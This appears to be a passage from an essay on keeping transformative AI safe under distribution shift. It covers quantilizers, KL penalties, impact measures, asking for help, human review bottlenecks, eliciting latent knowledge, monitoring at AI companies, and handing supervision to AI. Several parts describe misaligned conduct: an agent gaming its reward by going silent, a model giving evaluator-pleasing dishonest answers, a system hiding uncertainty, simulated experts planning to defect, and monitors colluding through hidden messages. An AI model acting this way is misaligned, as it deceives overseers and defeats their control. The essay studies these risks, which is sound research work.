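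The system might also be able to tell that the world was fake. Another of Carlsmith's examples is a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Developers can write a news story saying that this has happened, but an AI could ask for the factors and multiply them to check. A cure for cancer is harder to check, but a system that knew enough biology to help find one might notice that the simulated treatment wouldn't work, so the developers would need a real cure to make that part of the test convincing.

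## Methods that keep a system close to known behaviour

Developers who can't test how a system would act in a transformed world can try to limit it to actions that people already understand. A system built to cure cancer might choose only among plans that a good research team could have proposed, or stop and ask whenever a case looks unfamiliar. These limits could reduce the risk from untested values, but they might also prevent the system from curing cancer.

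### Picking from the better ordinary plans

An AI that always picks the plan with the highest score will pick a terrible one if the score leaves out something important. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a safer alternative called a "quantilizer", summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of known, trusted behaviour, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth.

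MIRI gives the example of an AI that could reduce cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. People would rarely propose this plan, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it even if it scored very well.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, includes a short proof that a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) its cost, which is never negative. Then:

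Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

This is the earlier M-fold bound on distribution shift with M = 1/q, except that developers now choose M. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and one base plan in a million leads to catastrophe, the expected cost at q = 0.01 is at most one in 10,000.

Now suppose that the plan that would cure cancer has a base probability of one in a billion.

| q | Highest possible chance of choosing the plan | Bound on expected cost |
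|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 1,000 |

The expected cost here is the probability of a catastrophe, which can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1,000 is uninformative. The bound already becomes useless at q = one in a million, even though the system would then still choose the plan at most once in 1,000 tries. This removes the guarantee, but it doesn't mean a catastrophe will follow.

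A cleverer design wouldn't avoid this trade-off. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that quantilizing gets the highest expected score of any method that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the known behaviour. A system that exceeds this limit puts extra weight on some action, and that action may be the one with the hidden harm.

The bound is useful only if base behaviour produces transformative plans much more often than catastrophes. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 were transformative, q could be 0.001 and the bound would be 0.1%. Thousands of software repairs, each of which a good programmer might have written, could add up to a large change without any improbable choice. A trusted person is much less likely to burn the world's GPUs than to write one of those repairs.

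The guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. Carey shows that it fails if the unscored effects of actions can be arbitrarily good as well as bad, because unmeasured benefits in ordinary behaviour can offset unmeasured harms. Suppose half the plans in the base distribution do 10 units of unmeasured good and half do 10 units of unmeasured harm. The average unmeasured effect is zero, but a quantilizer whose score happens to favour the harmful half does 10 units of harm each time. The harm could be any size, as long as the benefits in the other half were large enough to cancel it out in the average.

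In Carey's experiments, quantilizers beat systems that maximised a faulty score in all three simulated tasks. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers are supposed to improve on human behaviour, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in that task and did somewhat worse in the other two, so the experiments give the method modest support.

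The base distribution is also hard to obtain. The hopping task had about 3,800 recorded attempts, so the best 1% contained about 38. If q were one in a billion, developers would need about a billion recorded plans to expect one in the top fraction. In practice they would have to use a model that predicts rare human behaviour, and that model's mistakes would affect the result.

### Nine reviewed steps

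A system can choose a one-in-a-billion plan one step at a time. Suppose the plan has nine steps, each with a base probability of 0.1 once the earlier ones are complete. The whole plan then has a base probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each step likely, and people can review the result before the next one.

Each step's expected cost is at most ten times the base cost in the state the system has reached. If the base cost stays at one in a million, the total is at most 9 × 10 × 0.000001, or about one in 11,000, which is far below the earlier, useless bound of 1,000.

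The improvement comes from the assumption that base behaviour stays equally safe in every new state. People following the base distribution would complete the first eight steps only once in 100 million attempts. Even if their behaviour after those steps always led to catastrophe, it would add only one in 100 million to their average risk. An excellent average record is therefore almost no evidence of how safe they would be there.

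Here is the bound on the total if the base risk starts at one in a million and changes as the programme advances:

| Base risk from one step to the next | Bound on the total after nine steps |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.009% |
| Doubles | 0.5% |
| Grows tenfold | Useless by the sixth step |

The danger of ordinary behaviour could easily grow. At the seventh step, scientists might still normally approve reports, even if their signatures no longer mean that anyone has checked the data. Approving a report would then be much more dangerous than before, though just as ordinary. The original question of whether behaviour that was safe in familiar situations stays safe in new ones therefore applies to the base behaviour as well as the system's values.

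Reviewers could collect fresh demonstrations at each step, but not enough to confirm that the risk is as low as one in a million. If the real risk were one in 1,000, 1,000 demonstrations would still have a 37% chance of all going well. At that risk, the bound over nine steps would be 9%.

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing what to do. But it assumes that costs are independent, so it doesn't address the worry that early steps could make later ones more dangerous.

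### A penalty for leaving a trusted policy

Developers of language models already use a softer limit of this kind. They reward a model for good outputs but subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The training objective, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets it out, is to maximise:

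average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the new policy π produces. The best policy under this objective is:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Here R(y) is the reward for output y. A smaller β lets the reward change the model's behaviour more, but any output with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability.

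If a system chooses a plan of base probability p for certain, its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/p) nats, the unit of KL when using natural logarithms. That is 20.7 nats for the one-in-a-billion plan that produces the cure and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million catastrophe. Any KL limit loose enough to allow the cure therefore also allows the catastrophe, and which one the system chooses depends on the reward.

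*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem. The base policy is usually a model trained to predict what trusted people do. In a new situation, a good predictor has to give some probability to actions those people would never take. If it gives such an action a chance of one in 1,000, a system can take that action one time in 1,000 without any penalty.

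"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that novelty weakens a penalty for departing from predicted human behaviour, even when the predictor is ideal. An ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. One such hypothesis is that people behave normally until the first time anyone cures cancer, and from then on do whatever gets the system the most reward. No data from before the cure contradict it. If it takes 20 more bits to describe than the sensible hypothesis, it keeps about a millionth of the sensible one's weight. After the cure, the system could switch to maximising its reward for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

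The bound doesn't depend on how much data the predictor has or on how safely its human demonstrators behave. More data helps only as simple events that have never happened before run out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. A transformative programme would also keep producing such events, for example the first year without a cancer death.

They looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. A trained agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and another model rewarded the agent for positive replies from the student. When the agent was allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each silent reply counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the agent's first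 few replies, because once a conversation has gone silent, Mixtral assigns a high probability to further silence.

Even with a budget of 10 nats, the agent was often silent. That budget is enough to raise the probability of an outcome from a base of about one in 22,000 to certainty, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would look like this. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the untrained model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in about 89% of cases.

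The experiment shows a system using up its budget early to reach a simple, unhelpful pattern that it can then continue with little further penalty. Developers who look only at the average penalty per word could miss this. But a silent teacher is far less serious than a catastrophe, nobody can build the ideal predictor in the theorem, and the experiment didn't test the theorem's claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple.

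Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor, which keeps several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models of a hospital's doctors give treatment A probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, and treatment B probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%. The predictor gives A 60% and B 10%, and requests help the remaining 30% of the time. If the plausible models include the true one, this keeps the system's behaviour at least as close to the real doctors' as a direct penalty would.

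The requests become rarer because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. If that sum were 1, the chance of a request could be 10% or more for at most 1,000 decisions, and 1% or more for at most a million. Nobody knows how to compute a faithful version of this predictor for real systems.

Cohen and colleagues promise only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". That might be enough for transformative AI, since a million fast imitations of competent scientists could meet Karnofsky's definition without any of them doing something a scientist wouldn't. *When to use quantilization* similarly says that imitating human reasoning can produce superhuman speed but basically not superhuman quality. But the imitations would soon change the world they work in to one that no scientist has experienced, and limits on individual actions don't prevent this.

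### Penalties on impact

Impact measures are meant to limit how much a system changes the world. One of them, relative reachability, penalises an action for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if the system had done nothing. Deleting the only copy of a hospital's records would incur a large penalty, because no later action could bring them back.

Another, attainable utility preservation, looks at how an action changes the system's own ability to achieve a set of N test goals. In simplified form, the system maximises:

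R(a) − λ · (1/N) · Σ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(nothing)|

R(a) is the reward for action a, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Vᵢ(a) is how well the system could do at test goal i after taking that action. Taking over a network of laboratories would help with many possible goals, so the penalty would be large even if none of the test goals involved laboratories.

These measures also penalise the change people wanted. After a cure, a world where cancer kills millions every year is much harder to reach, and relative reachability penalises the system for that. Attainable utility preservation does better, because it may penalise a cure only slightly if the system's own abilities stay the same. But the agency would probably give a successful system more laboratories and authority, which would increase its abilities and therefore the penalty.

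Suppose a cure earns a reward of 4 and changes the system's ability to achieve the test goals by 0.5 on average, while taking over the laboratory network earns 3 and changes it by 0.3. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the cure is better than doing nothing only when λ is below 8, and the takeover is better than doing nothing whenever λ is below 10. Any penalty weak enough to allow the cure therefore also allows the takeover. With other numbers, the penalty could allow the cure and rule out the takeover, but nothing guarantees that useful changes have the smaller penalty.

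One reply is that the AI can deliver a design and let people carry it out. For example, the system would write instructions for making a drug, and people would manufacture it, test it and decide who gets it. This resembles Drexler's arrangement, in which AI services offer options and people make the decisions. The system's action is small even if the result transforms medicine, and people can stop at any stage.

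The reply works only if the measure ignores what people do with the design, because a measure that counts those consequences penalises the cure again. But a measure that ignores them also permits the compound that hides tumours from PET scans, since that compound does no harm until somebody takes it. Protection then depends on the people who check designs, and whether they can check unfamiliar work is a separate question.

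Designs also work better for drug development, where proposals already go through trials before widespread use, than for defending a hospital network against a fast intruder.

### Noticing novelty and asking for help

A system could also work freely in familiar situations and slow down when it notices that it has left them. Safety engineers define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which they claim a system is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a system's safety guarantees may not hold outside this range and that it's hard to know when the system has left it. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a self-driving car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the car may have seen too few examples to learn the sign.

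*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) tests this idea on CoinRun, the game in which an agent had learned to go right instead of getting the coin. At each moment the agent could continue or ask for help, and if it asked, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. The two best methods were asking whenever the agent's most likely move had a low probability and asking with a fixed chance at every moment. More sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level.

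Plaut suspects that moving the coin, a small yellow object, is a subtler change than the detectors usually face. That should worry anyone relying on detectors to catch a value-relevant shift, since the glucose compound also barely changed the inputs. Asking for help at a fixed rate worked because an agent that has taken a long time has probably missed the coin. But going to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, and if it killed the agent, help would often come too late.

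In another experiment that Plaut summarises, 12 language models attempted 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Instructions on when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so some of the improvement may have come from the mention of safety rather than the option to quit.

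Plaut and his colleagues have also proved that a system can avoid irreparable mistakes by asking for help. In their model, the system asks a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike anything it has experienced. Without help, avoiding such mistakes is impossible in general. For example, if a system must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, trial and error is no use because the first error is permanent.

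They prove that the number of questions the system asks and its regret both grow more slowly than the number of decisions T. Regret is how far the system's total expected reward falls short of the mentor's. As T grows, the share of decisions that need a question and the average shortfall per decision both go to zero.

The theorem allows very different numbers of questions in practice. Suppose the cancer system makes a million decisions a day for ten years, so that T is 3.65 billion. If the number of questions grows as the square root of T, the system asks about 60,000 in total, or 17 a day. If it grows as T^0.9, the system asks about 400 million, or 110,000 a day, and at ten minutes each the agency would need about 2,300 people to answer them.

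The theorem also assumes that the system can transfer what it learns between similar situations and can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut calls perfect measurement unrealistic, and gives an example where the choice of measure matters. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray look almost the same, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. For the same reason, it would have to place the glucose compound far from compounds that really kill tumours. Someone, or the system itself, would need to know that this difference matters before the system could recognise the case as unfamiliar.

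Plaut describes another theorem for a system that has no mentor but can fall back on a safe default and gradually explore beyond familiar cases. The theorem assumes that rewards don't drop suddenly between similar situations and that each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution. A system that changes its own inputs breaks the second assumption. Plaut also accepts that a misaligned system might conceal its uncertainty to avoid asking for help. He intends the method to help train a system to be aligned, not to detect a misaligned one.

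Even if all its assumptions hold, the first theorem compares the system only with its mentor. If the mentor doesn't know how to cure cancer, a system that never finds a cure can still satisfy the theorem. The cancer system could go further by doing the same things as the mentor, but much faster and in many more laboratories. It would then reach new situations sooner, however, and the mentor would have less time to work out what to do in each.

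## Human supervision of unfamiliar work

The argument seems to have a simple answer if the mentor is a team of qualified people with enough time. The cancer system can propose anything, and people approve each consequential step before it happens. Even if step 2 is true, people would judge the new situations by their own values, so the system's untested values would matter much less.

Human supervision works only if people notice that a situation is new, understand it well enough to judge it, and act before the harm becomes irreversible. With the compound that hides tumours from PET scans, a reviewer has to notice that it differs from thousands of others, work out that the tumours are still alive, and withdraw the compound before patients give up a treatment they need.

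*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action as AI agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and allows fewer approvals for agents that prove reliable. This is sensible, but an agent's record covers only the kinds of situations it has already faced. For example, ordering 10,000 chemicals without a mistake is little evidence of how well an agent would choose patients for a trial.

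### When no single decision matters much

Sometimes people can safely correct mistakes after they happen. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but developers keep training it on the decisions it meets, and it adapts before its mistakes do much harm. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate the difficult cases.

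To make this precise, he considers a system that makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost if the system behaves well from then on, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining takes a decision into account. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that has the intended values, to at most a constant times:

ρ · k · √T

The average loss per decision is then at most about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. Suppose ρ is $100, the constant is 1 and the delay k is ten decisions. The average loss is at most $10 after 10,000 decisions and $1 after a million. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, the bound after a million is still $100 per decision, which is no better than the worst case. Because k counts decisions, a system that works ten times faster needs retraining ten times as often, which makes it even harder to fit reviews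 into the time available.

A standard theorem gives a bound of this kind for simple training problems with a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks don't have a bowl-shaped loss, and Christiano argues only informally that they should behave similarly. He also assumes that someone can score the decisions well, though he concedes that it may take years to find out which decision was best.

Suppose the cancer system books time on the laboratory's microscopes. A bad booking wastes an afternoon, the researchers complain, and the next version does better. This kind of correction works even if the microscopes are of a kind that didn't exist during training. Now suppose the system has designed a virus that kills tumour cells and spreads from person to person, and it recommends releasing it. If the virus also harms healthy people, nobody can recall it. That one decision can do more harm than all the others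 together, and retraining the system afterwards won't help the people who are already infected.

Small decisions can also add up to serious harm. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards force any large change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what it was doing. The cancer system might recommend closing a radiotherapy unit every month because the new drugs work better. Each closure would be easy to reverse at the time, but after ten years there might be nobody left who could run a unit, and the tumours might have become resistant to the drugs.

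One reader commented on the post that existing techniques are good enough to consider low-stakes alignment solved. That may be right for the microscope bookings, but to supervise the closures, reviewers have to understand where a long series of reasonable decisions is leading.

### Checking and producing

Yudkowsky doubts that people could check an AI's proposals for a pivotal act, including its contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that this view is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that experience in research and development shows that checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

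*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that research would go little faster than it does now if people directed what the AI learned. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Christiano's claim, which is about checking results rather than steering the research. Suppose an AI explores 100 ideas, one of them works, and a person needs a day to understand each. Checking the successful idea takes one day, but understanding every idea before the AI may pursue it takes 100 days. People might also reject useful lessons, because a skill can look pointless until someone needs it. Gillen and Barnett compare this to the difficulty of convincing students that maths is useful.

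Both claims can therefore be true. Supervision can be quick if people can judge the result without following the work that led to it. Whether they can do so depends on the kind of work.

A machine-checked proof is close to ideal. Lean checks every step, regardless of how the system found the proof or how many attempts failed first. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

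A drug trial also lets people judge something they don't understand. If doctors assign patients at random to a new drug or an old one, and clearly more of those on the new drug are alive five years later, that is good evidence that it works, even if nobody can explain why. But the trial still takes five years if an AI designed the drug. And if the trial measured tumours on PET scans, it would favour a compound that hides tumours from the scans, a problem that measuring survival could expose.

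Economic policy is much harder to check. Suppose a government adopts a pension system that an AI designed. There is no identical country to compare it with, people change how they save, and the full effects may take decades to appear. By then, reversing the policy would hurt people who had planned around it. The government could try the policy in one region first, but that wouldn't show what happens when a whole country's savings move at once. People may also disagree about what counts as success. Christiano's claim was about research and development, and it is much less convincing for economic policy.

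Some research decisions are more like economic policy than a proof. Gillen and Barnett give the example of choosing a research direction, which involves many small judgements that take a lot of work to check. Honest researchers often reach dead ends, so a bad direction isn't strong evidence of bad intentions. A system with unwanted goals could also run experiments that made a useless direction look promising. In the cancer programme, reviewers might be able to check every drug and still not know whether the system had chosen the right drugs to study.

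### Asking the system

Reviewers who can't understand the work can ask the system to explain it. With the compound, they could ask whether the tumours are dead. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study whether training can make the system answer honestly when the people asking can't observe the fact themselves. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most likely.

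Let y be a possible answer, P_A the probabilities in the system's own model of the world, and P the true probabilities. Friedl and colleagues generously assume that the evaluator who scores the answers knows the true probabilities but sees only part of the evidence. Then:

honest answer = the y with the highest P_A(y | what the system observes)

rewarded answer = the y with the highest P(y | what the evaluator observes)

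Suppose the system knows how the compound works and estimates a 2% chance that a patient's tumours are dead. The evaluator sees only a clear scan, and 97% of patients with clear scans have dead tumours. The honest answer is "alive", but the evaluator would reward "dead". Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that gives the answer the evaluator would reward.

If every clear scan in training came from a patient whose tumours really were dead, an honest system and an evaluation simulator gave the same answers and earned the same reward. The main theorem covers this situation. It shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system if the evaluator never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some situation outside it, and if the training method does not favour any one of the systems that perform equally well in training.

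They also prove a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the system can learn the pattern in those mistakes, every fully capable system will be an evaluation simulator, because honest answers would receive less reward. A system is fully capable if it chooses the best policy for its training objective under every possible shift.

Friedl and colleagues make some assumptions that favour honesty. They assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, so nobody has to ask about "cancer cells" after the system has abandoned that category. They also assume that each question refers unambiguously to one variable. The stronger result also inherits a limit from Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models, which covers only decisions that don't change the environment.

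The main theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training may well favour one over the other, because reporting what a network already believes might be easier to learn than modelling what the evaluator would believe, or it might be harder. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could instead base feedback on methods for examining a model's internal workings.

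People can also learn to observe more. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. A biopsy would likewise let doctors examine the tumours directly, but someone would first have to distrust the scan. Friedl and colleagues also doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

### When reviewers fall behind

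People can also fail to keep up with work they understand well. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose technology chief set a public target in June 2025. Within a year, engineers were to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which someone normally reviews before it is added.

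The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and accounted for other changes at the company by using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Using its more cautious method, the study attributes an increase of about 46% to AI, but the exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

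The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The average load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the company shifted much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

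The typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers can read carefully and approve without commenting, but they probably didn't have twice as much time to do so.

Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

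This company was close to Christiano's low-stakes setting, because engineers can usually undo a bad change to a program. Most of the work was also familiar. The study therefore shows how volume alone affects human review, and it may understate how hard it is to supervise work that reviewers also struggle to understand.

People see even less of the work at the companies that build the most capable AI. Using information the companies chose to publish, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) calculates that OpenAI escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' runs for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

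These tiny shares aren't alarming in themselves, since most transcripts are presumably harmless and people read some of the most suspicious ones. But people now depend on the monitors to find those, so if a monitor doesn't flag a new kind of problem, probably nobody will read the transcript. Reading 50 transcripts at random wouldn't help much, because a problem that occurred in one transcript in 1,000 would turn up in such a sample only about 5% of the time.

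The companies also have a strong reason to reduce human involvement further. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, the same sessions would take about a fifth of the time.

### Handing supervision to AI

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) that researchers like him should focus on safely replacing themselves with AI agents, and leave the control of vastly more powerful systems to those agents. He doesn't think the world would necessarily be safe after that, but he thinks human researchers would have dealt with most of the risks they can reduce.

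Before handing supervision to AIs, developers would need evidence that the AIs judge at least as well as the people they replace. Developers could get some of this evidence by planting faults in the cancer programme and comparing how many the AIs and the people find. They would also need evidence that the AIs will keep judging honestly after people stop checking them, and planted faults can't provide much of that.

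*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* suggests simulating many versions of a trusted expert, different enough to make different mistakes, so that they can notice and correct each other's. A simulated expert might still behave well on six-month tasks while planning to defect once it is allowed to build its successor. The paper makes a hopeful case for the handover and says developers might detect such a plan, but it presents "massive distribution shifts", or very unfamiliar situations, as likely to be harder to deal with than this kind of deception.

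The benefit of many supervisors depends on how different they are. If ten supervisors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they share a blind spot because they learned from the same data, that chance could be as high as 20%.

Gillen and Barnett expect AI monitors to make it somewhat harder for a misaligned system to escape or delay its work, but they don't think monitors make much difference overall. A powerful monitor could collude with the system it watches through messages that people can't detect. A weaker monitor might be safe but unable to follow the work, so it could miss a security hole in an algorithm unlike any it had seen. The collusion argument depends on the powerful monitor already having bad values, which is part of what Gillen and Barnett are trying to show, but their objection to weak monitors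 doesn't depend on this.

A supervisor could also fail without colluding with anyone. While people still check its decisions, a supervisor that favours protecting patients and one that favours agreeing with human reviewers would approve the same compounds. After the handover, the two supervisors could make different decisions about compounds that no human has assessed. The handover is therefore a value-relevant shift for the supervisor, even if the laboratory and its compounds stay the same. If developers add another AI to watch the supervisor, that AI could fail in the same way.

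Developers could reduce the risk by handing over only decisions that people can reverse. The cancer system could continue its research while AI supervisors watched, and people would step in when they found a problem. The release of the virus would have to wait until people understood and approved it. This is roughly how the leading AI companies work now. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people there still set the overall direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But AI agents already filter and summarise the test results people use to make those decisions.
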